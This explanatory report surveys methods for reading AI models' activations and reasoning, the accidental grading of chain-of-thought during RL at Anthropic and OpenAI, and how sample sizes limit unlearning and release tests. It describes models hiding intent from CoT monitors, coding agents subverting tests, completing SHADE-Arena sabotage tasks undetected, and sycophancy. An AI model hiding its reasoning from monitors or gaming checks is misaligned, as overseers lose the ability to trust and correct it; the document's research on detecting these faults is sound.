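These results are more informative than the benchmarks that researchers had used for earlier verbalisers. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined one in which each question concerns a fact about something in the input text, such as the currency of the United States. They gave Patchscopes and LIT the target's activations. For a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, with no activations. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B:

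| Question | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| A food's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| An athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| A star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

LIT was significantly better on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on food, so on average it had no advantage. Patchscopes did much worse, even though it produced one output for each layer of the verbaliser and got credit if any output contained the answer. With another model, Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.68 for text only, 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

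The baseline does well because the verbaliser stores the same facts as the target. If it can decode from the activations that the text mentions the United States, it can output "dollar" without decoding any information about the dollar from them.

Li and colleagues next tested whether activations contain enough of the text for this to work. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the original text from activations at layer 15. They passed the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3, again without activations. When the reconstruction used every token's activations, the average score matched LIT's 0.64. With only one token's activation, the best version averaged about 0.3. That is below the 0.38 for Patchscopes in the table, but well above the roughly 0.1 Patchscopes scored when it was also limited to one layer of each model.

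*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this problem text inversion. The experiment shows that a verbaliser could get LIT's score by recovering the input and answering from that, but it doesn't show that LIT works this way.

### When the verbaliser and the target know different things

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with a country of origin and favourite foods, drinks, sports, games and music. They fine-tuned the target on biographies and interviews, so that it knew these facts and the verbaliser didn't. They made three versions of the data:

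- In the original version, the attributes matched what a reader might guess from the person's name.
- In the shuffled version, they no longer did.
- In the fantasy version, the names and attributes were made up.

LIT named the right country 72% of the time on the original version and 3% of the time on the shuffled one. On the fantasy version, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero for all six attributes, although the target had learned them. When the verbaliser read activations from a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

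In the opposite test, Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on the fantasy facts and had it read activations from a target that had not been trained on them, an ordinary Llama 3. If the verbaliser's answers had reflected only what the target had learned, it should have scored zero. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. The verbaliser had apparently learned at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so guessing among them would account for some of this, but even those guesses came from its own training.

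A high score on the original benchmark therefore can't show that a tool reads the target's internal knowledge, because a verbaliser that recovers only the text would score about as well. The likelihood ratio is close to 1. This criticism of the benchmark leaves open whether a given tool ever reads more than the text.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues provide evidence that oracles sometimes do get their answers from the activations. They built their own version of the test with shuffled facts and gave the target only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The facts were in neither the text nor the oracle's training data. Their oracles for open models named attributes correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbaliser. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

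These scores are low, but the best possible score is unknown. The fine-tuned targets correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes-or-no answer. The activations for a name may therefore encode the facts only weakly, which could also explain some of the failures Li and colleagues found.

### Descriptions that identify an activation without being true

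An NLA's reconstructor must rebuild the activation from the description alone, so a description unrelated to the activation would fail. This seems to be a safeguard that the other tools lack, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still misdescribe it.

In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA wrongly claimed that a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle. The false claim still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. In their tests, deleting true claims from descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

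*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a true description of an activation always scored better than descriptions of other activations. But when the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, the true one scored better in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Substituting a description of another activation increased the reconstruction's angular error by 23.86 degrees, while substituting a fluent false description of the same activation increased it by only 0.06 degrees. The training reward therefore barely penalises the verbaliser for such false claims.

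Longer training may not remove false or unsupported claims from the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased under the standard method, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

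The reconstruction loss can also keep improving while a description becomes less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B. Throughout training, they tested whether a description revealed when a book was written, and whether it mentioned a plausible technique for a maths problem. Scores on both tests rose early and later declined, although reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may replace this information with details that help the reconstructor more.

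In the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on generic text, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model. That model had read invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward-model errors, and some NLA descriptions named the study. The name could have come from the verbaliser's own weights, as in Li and colleagues' test with mismatched knowledge. This hardly matters for the audit, since those weights originally came from the audited model, but a correct description isn't enough to show that the activation contained the name. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models, which is some evidence that the activations mattered.

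### Oracles that learn not to report a secret

The faults described so far cause a tool to report things it didn't get from the activations. Training can also make a tool leave out information it did get from them. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of the words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Cooperative copies gave clues without saying the word, and strict copies refused requests to reveal it.

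They then trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen and others on activations from the copies with secrets. Every oracle learned from the same questions and answers. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be best at reading that model, but it was worse. These are the results for cooperative copies trained only on the word game:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
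|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Some of the activations came from replies in which the model was giving clues, so an oracle could have guessed the word from the clues. All three kinds of oracle had the same clues, so this can't explain the differences between them. Strict copies were harder for every oracle, and the differences between oracles were smaller, but training on the same secret again gave no reliable advantage.

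The drop from 94% to 71% suggests that training on a model with a secret did some general damage. The further drop to 35% is specific to the word. Bersia and Gaintseva confirmed this with models that hid both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

The information was still present in the oracle. Probes on its activations in a late layer identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing, and undoing its fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 made the correct word more likely again. But Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their probes on the target models may have recognised the individual model rather than its word, since the same models supplied both training and test examples. The probes inside the oracle may have the same weakness.

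A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore traces of the secret because they were present throughout its training but never helped it answer a question. Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact mechanism, and they tested only one underlying model. Anthropic's NLA sometimes found the hidden motive even though it started from the audited model, so this failure isn't inevitable. But an auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model may be teaching it to overlook that model's secret. If the auditor has an earlier version without the secret, training the oracle on that version would avoid the problem.

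### Controls for borrowed answers and blind spots

Reading the answers would not reveal either fault. "Dollar" is correct whether the verbaliser read it from the activations or inferred it from the words "United States". An oracle with a blind spot for "leaf" still gives a clear answer, and Bersia and Gaintseva found that such oracles often gave a wrong word with high confidence. The same oracles could name many of the other secrets, so a demonstration using one of those would probably succeed.

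A text-only baseline shows whether a task requires activations at all. Removing the activations from the verbaliser's input gives a null model, which shows how much the verbaliser can answer from its own knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends this as a standard check. It also tested public oracles for Qwen3 on three tasks where recovering nearby text wouldn't help, and the oracles performed at or near chance. Asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

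Bauer and colleagues blame some of the poor results on scoring. On a task about whether a model was just agreeing with the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, for an AUROC of 0.83. They also found that the oracle beat a text-only baseline at explaining why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens, more than Qwen3-8B scored from the full text. Even this advantage may not come from deep inside the model, since *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracle's correct answers on a similar task mostly seemed to repeat keywords near the activation.

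The result also depends on which model is the baseline. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate reading NLA descriptions than reading the text itself. The NLA revealed information that Qwen couldn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the NLA for these questions.

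To test whether an answer reflects the target's knowledge or the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues suggest asking questions that the two answer differently. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when it receives the activations, that is evidence that it is using them.

A model with a planted secret can serve as a positive control because the secret does not appear in the text. A researcher can detect the blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found only by planting the secret before training the oracle on that model. Testing only the oracle trained on the original Qwen would not have revealed the problem.

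Planted secrets can also show how far to trust an answer. Bauer and colleagues had an oracle guess each secret word ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight guesses agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that agreement among twenty answers gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers, and that five known secret words were enough to tune this measure. Agreement is less likely to catch a systematic error, since an oracle can repeat the same wrong word.

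Success with planted secrets doesn't guarantee success with behaviour that arises naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary prompts and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

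They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

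## Reasoning traces graded by accident during training

Verbalisers are meant to put a model's activations into words. Many current models also write out their own reasoning, because developers train them to work through a problem in text before they answer or act. This text is called a chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally exposed this text to the programs and models that set the reward in some of their training. A model rewarded for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well, and the resulting trace can look just like an honest one.

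### Why developers read the reasoning

A model's actions often don't reveal their purpose. A coding agent that edits a test may be fixing a mistake or making a broken program appear to work. In 2025, OpenAI gave an automated monitor a coding agent's reasoning as well as its actions and final outputs. The agent had to make a set of tests pass, and the monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

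OpenAI measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning with a score called g-mean². *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code for it. The score multiplies the share of relevant cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

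Anthropic relies less on reasoning traces. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it expressed little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. It argued more narrowly that the model's reasoning is less sophisticated when it isn't written out. Mythos Preview does better on mathematics and programming when it can write out its steps, and if a topic is missing from the text, the model can only have reasoned about it within single passes through the network. This is reassuring about complicated plans, but Anthropic concedes that some harmful behaviour, such as subtle underperformance, may not need much written reasoning.

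### How grading changes the value of a trace

An episode of reinforcement learning is one attempt at a training task. It consists of the reasoning, c, and the actions and answer, a. Developers who want to keep the reasoning informative compute the reward from a alone, as R(a). If the grader also receives the reasoning, the reward becomes R(a, c).

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task and takes the same forbidden shortcut each time, but mentions it in only two of the reasoning traces. A grader that sees only the results misses the shortcut and gives every attempt a reward of 1. Under the GRPO rule, all four advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. A grader that also reads the reasoning might give 0.9 to the two attempts that mention the shortcut and 1 to the others. The mean is then 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the attempts that mention the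 shortcut get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. Training therefore discourages the model from mentioning the shortcut but not from taking it. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a deduction of only 0.01 would produce the same advantages, though it would matter much less in a group whose rewards also differed for other reasons.

In research from 2025, OpenAI researchers found signs of this effect. According to the passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, training the reasoning to meet specific criteria may improve performance in the short run but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent. The researchers advised against putting strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of leading models.

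After training in which reasoning traces were graded, a trace that reveals misbehaviour is still strong evidence, but a clean trace is weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose that well-behaved attempts produce clean traces 99% of the time and misbehaving ones 20% of the time. A clean trace then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.20, or about 5, in favour of good behaviour. If grading raises the rate for misbehaving attempts from 20% to 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.24. Individual traces need not look any different, so someone has to check how training produced them, because reading more of them won't expose the fault.

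### The errors at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card (the document of test results that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. In the card for the next version, Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately from late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

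On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error, which had given the code that computed the reward access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes covered using a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, one of which was the model for which Anthropic had reported the smaller error.

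Anthropic redacted part of its public description of the error, and the rest doesn't give a start date or explain how anyone found the error. It is therefore clearer how many models the error affected than how long it lasted. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, notes that the error went unnoticed for a long time. Commenters on the post added that accidental grading also affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8, whose system card appeared on May 28, which brings the number of affected models to five.

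The commenters disagreed about whether the exposure mattered. One argued that on a task such as operating a computer, the grader only needs to check whether the model completed it, so the reasoning shouldn't affect the reward. Another replied that a grader model might well penalise a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's report supports the second view for at least some episodes, because the reward code sometimes included preference models, which score text by how good it seems. Anthropic considers some effect on the model's reasoning plausible but doesn't know how large.

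The models' behaviour did change on SHADE-Arena, a test in which researchers instruct a model to complete a harmful side task while a monitor watches. Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic suggested two possible reasons: early training on the reasoning of older models, and a habit of doing some of the thinking in the visible reply. The larger grading error is a third possible reason, which readers of the card could not have considered. But the two models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't show that the grading error caused the drop.

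A comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, however, provides some evidence that grading 7.8% of episodes had done little damage. According to the same comments, the sharp reduction in exposure had no significant effect on how often the model completed SHADE-Arena's side tasks undetected, or on its results in OpenAI's monitorability tests. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, so Opus 4.8 could have inherited habits that its predecessors learned from grading.

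Anthropic also checked whether the reasoning contained information that a human reader would miss. For Opus 4.6, researchers trained one copy of the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts with their original reasoning and another on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased. Both copies did about equally well on competition problems, so the model's performance didn't depend on anything that paraphrasing removed. This is a good test for hidden codes, at least in mathematics, but it can't detect an intention that a trace leaves out, because the paraphrase will leave it out too.

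Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 judges that the model's written reasoning reflected its subsequent actions well. But it reports that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, and that analyses of its activations gave preliminary evidence that the model sometimes did this without writing it down.

### How OpenAI found its own error

In its critique of Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake. It cited excerpts from the reasoning of an older model, o3, as evidence that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. It had also heard that people at OpenAI were working hard to keep the reasoning out of training.

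OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake. In some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the language models that graded each attempt had seen its reasoning. OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its account, and Redwood published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The excerpts from o3 may have been honest, but they were not evidence about how OpenAI trained later models.

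OpenAI found the error by scanning past training runs, not by reading traces. It used a system it had built to detect automatically when training grades the chain of thought. Such a scan checks the training process directly, so it can find the fault even if every trace looks fine. The scan came too late to protect the affected models, but Redwood hopes the system will stop the problem from recurring.

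The length of the exposure is hard to establish here too. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but Redwood Research couldn't tell whether this was 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or only of the portion that included such grading.

### Was the damage small?

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed. OpenAI's evidence came from three kinds of test:

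- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two versions of the grader without access whose prompts differed slightly.
- It tracked the monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant it also repeated the training and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
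- It deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding confident, to see how much training it took to change them. The amounts of training it tried were not enough to change them, and all but one of the experiments graded more samples than the accident had for any released model.

These results make a large, general effect unlikely. Redwood's main reservation is that they could miss a small or specific one. If two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of scores. Redwood suggested, as a more informative figure, the average difference between the rewards with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training.

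The monitorability score has a similar blind spot. In one of Redwood's hypothetical examples, a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The share of all episodes in which grading punishes the admission is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its score, stayed the same. Redwood guesses that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens, so even this tiny share could amount to 150 million tokens. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons, and the true amount of training is commercially sensitive.

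Redwood assumes that the effect of weak pressure is proportional to its size. On that assumption, if the reasoning affects the reward one ten-thousandth as much as everything else does, training on a million episodes changes the reasoning about as much as 100 episodes in which it alone determined the reward. The GRPO example shows that this could underestimate the effect, since a tiny deduction matters as much as a large one when the other rewards are tied. OpenAI's experiments with deliberate grading don't need this assumption, but Redwood points out that different properties of the reasoning may change at different speeds, and would like the experiments repeated for rare admissions of bad intentions.

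Redwood estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It saw perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to leave something worrying out of their reasoning, such as a goal of gaining power. Even then, it expected the reasoning to reveal most attempts at a damaging action. The greater harm would be that researchers missed early evidence of a bad goal. Redwood said its agreement depends partly on trust. The published account would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to look good.

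### Checking what the grader receives

Redwood Research argued that Anthropic could have caught its larger error cheaply. Someone who knew what to look for could have drawn 100 random episodes and read exactly what the reward code or reward model received. If a share q of episodes is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For the three known faults, this gives:

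| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | More than 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6, the smaller error | Less than 0.01% | Less than 1% |

This is still a spot check, but of the grader's input, where the fault is visible. Rare faults need something more systematic, since a fault in 0.01% of episodes would take about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Redwood proposed a test that a program could run at scale. It would change the reasoning in an episode, leave everything else alone, and compute the reward again:

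R(a, c′) − R(a, c)

If the grader can't see the reasoning, the difference should be zero apart from the grader's ordinary randomness. The test is similar to randomising a network's weights to see whether a saliency map changes, except that here the desired result is no change.

Redwood estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks. It called its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation, so these time estimates are rough guesses too. It suspected that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. A commenter compared the problem to ordinary software development, where automated tests routinely block a faulty change before release.

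Anthropic checks its training tasks beforehand for errors in the reward. It has found and fixed numerous problems, but it hasn't measured how many the process misses, and it knows that some got through. Researchers ran a positive control on a different safeguard, the monitoring of episodes during training. They gave a key component of the monitor a set of realistic reward hacks, and it detected about 90% of them often enough to trigger a severe warning. Anthropic doesn't train models against this monitor, so that its warnings remain independent evidence. But the test concerned bad behaviour by the model, so the high detection rate isn't evidence that the monitor would notice a grader reading text it shouldn't.

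Anthropic had already accepted part of the criticism. It wrote that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security didn't pose significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but that the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models. Redwood Research credited Anthropic for its openness and didn't consider the incidents representative of its safety work, because Anthropic's case for the model's safety relied little on readable reasoning. Redwood was concerned that similar lapses could invalidate tests that a company does rely on.

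Training can shape a model's reasoning in ways that even a perfect check for direct grading would miss. A model can learn from an older model's traces, and rewards for the final answer can change how it writes its reasoning. Redwood Research thinks either could easily have mattered more than OpenAI's accident, and warned companies and activists against focusing too much on accidental grading.

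## Sample outputs: an unlearning method and the GPT-4o update

The calculation behind Redwood Research's proposal to read 100 random training episodes also applies to a model's outputs. Developers often read a few dozen replies before they release a model or announce that a training method works. If those replies show no problems, what developers can rule out depends on how many they read and, even more, on how they chose the prompts.

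### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer draws n prompts at random from real use, reads one reply to each and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

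| Clean replies | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Failures this allows per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Twenty clean replies are therefore compatible with a model that fails about one time in seven.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such research, also recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. Likewise, if a reader notices only half of a language model's failures, the bound doubles, and 20 replies that seem clean are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

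Prompts that the developer picks by hand give no bound on the failure rate. Suppose a model fails on the 5% of real prompts in which someone asks for an opinion on an unwise plan. A developer who writes 300 prompts about history and programming will see no failures, and 3,000 more like them won't reveal any. The chance of missing the fault depends on which prompts the developer tends to write, and the formula doesn't account for that. Deliberately difficult prompts may be more reassuring than random ones, but they don't yield a failure rate either.

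### A model that seemed to forget Harry Potter

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous technical information, without the expense of training a new model. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The unlearning took about one GPU-hour, whereas Meta used more than 184,000 to train the model.

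Eldan and Russinovich needed to estimate what a model that had never read the books would write at each point in the text. They trained a copy of Llama further on the books, which raised its scores for words specific to them, and then moved the original scores the other way:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v lists the model's scores for every possible next token, and α was 5. They used GPT-4 to compile about 1,500 terms from the books and a generic replacement for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and took the baseline scores from text containing the replacements. They then fine-tuned the model to continue the original passages with the generic words.

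The new completions looked convincing. The original model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the fine-tuned model wrote "a talking cat and a dragon".

For a broader test, they collected 300 prompts based on random passages from the books and had GPT-4 grade the completions. A completion scored 1 if it revealed something unique to the books and 0.2 if it introduced a typical theme, such as wizards, that the prompt hadn't hinted at. The average score, which they called Familiarity, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, equivalent to about two explicit references in 300 completions. They considered GPT-4 an inaccurate grader, so they also inspected the final model's completions by hand. Accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by less than 3 percentage points.

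Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. When they asked for famous fictional schools, for example, the model listed Hogwarts. They warned that their prompts might miss knowledge that a more determined questioner could extract, and they published the model so others could try to extract it.

### The same model on trivia questions

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took up the invitation in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Some of their tests supported the original result. They measured Familiarity 77% below the original model's, a large drop, though smaller than the 98% in Eldan and Russinovich's figures. It also stayed lower in Spanish and Russian, although the original model did poorly in those languages too. As a baseline, they told the original Llama to act as if it knew nothing about the books, which lowered its Familiarity less than unlearning had.

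Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions about the books. Most of the gap between the unlearned model and the original disappeared when the models chose between two answers, and the unlearned model did slightly better when they wrote short answers.

One possible reason is that Familiarity scores rise when the model uses vocabulary it was trained to avoid, and it can answer "A" or "B" without that vocabulary. That doesn't explain the short answers, which often require a name. The format probably mattered too, since the method had trained the model to change how it continues passages, not how it answers questions.

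Linear probes gave similar results, reading the correct answers to easy questions from the unlearned model's activations as accurately as from the original's. Lynch and colleagues also tried CCS, the method for training truth probes without labels, but its accuracy varied more between layers, possibly because some probes had found another consistent feature. Unlearning also reduced the model's familiarity with four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films, a side effect that the general benchmarks had not revealed.

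Although the original completions fairly represented how the model continued passages from the books, they did not reliably show whether it had retained the books' content.

A single reply can be misleading even when the question is fixed. Researchers often test models with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, whereas chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested the same Harry Potter model both ways in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. The model's greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but some of its randomly sampled answers were correct.

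For each question, Scholten and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the probability of a leak. With S leaks in n replies, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. When S is zero, this reduces to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula for a clean sample. The bound exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The model may have leaked less than 10% of the time on those questions, because a bound can also be high when there are few replies. Each bound applies only to the exact wording of its question.

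### Unlearning tests in 2025 and 2026

A low leak rate offers little protection if someone can keep asking. A sample of 300 clean replies allows a leak rate of 1%, and at that rate 128 attempts would produce at least one leak 72% of the time. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore score a model by the most revealing of k replies:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Here each S is 1 if a reply implies the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. They applied the score to TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Their null model had never been trained on the authors to be forgotten. NPO is an unlearning method adapted from DPO, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. Their own method, RULE, repeatedly searches for leaks during training and adds them to the material to be forgotten.

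| Model | One reply | Most revealing of 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Never trained on the authors | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The null model, which had never seen the authors, scored 0.622, presumably by guessing. NPO's 0.745 was 0.123 above that level and the original model's score was 0.264 above it, so by this measure NPO removed slightly more than half of the excess. Without the null model for comparison, NPO's score would look like a near-total failure. RULE scored so far below the null model that it can't be reproducing the behavior of a model that never saw the authors. It apparently suppresses even the correct guesses such a model would make, which may be desirable for secrets but isn't the same as forgetting.

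In another experiment, an NPO model gave gibberish when researchers asked for free-form answers, a problem its multiple-choice score had hidden. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, the model stayed at 26%, about the level of guessing, however many replies the researchers drew, which looked like thorough unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise recommends open-ended questions, because multiple-choice scores don't fully capture this kind of damage.

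Tests can also make unlearning look worse than it is. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a model released before TOFU existed and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model's score recovers after retraining, the model may have learned such patterns rather than regained the knowledge that was removed.

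Prompts can also carry information. Feng and colleagues estimated that one type of optimised prompt could hold about 1,500 bits, enough to encode the answers it seemed to recover, which required about 1,430. Lynch and colleagues' trivia result is less vulnerable to this objection than tests that retrain the model, because the questions alone gave the model little new information about the books.

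By August 2026, researchers had better tests but no method that passed all of them. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compared five unlearning methods on questions about hazardous biology. On Llama 3 8B, two of the methods cut accuracy from 69% to 25% and 26%, so direct questions barely distinguished them. Under deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge, accuracy reached 60% for one method but only 28% for the other. However, the more resistant method also left the model with 26% accuracy on 100 safe questions about neighbouring topics, compared with 100% for the original model.

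The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a model answers harmless questions badly when they contain words from the removed material. Methods have been hard to compare, partly because researchers used different measures on different benchmarks. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) combines the main methods, benchmarks and stress tests in one program to make comparison easier.

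### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI had the opposite experience with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update tested well, but some of the people who tried it had doubts. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

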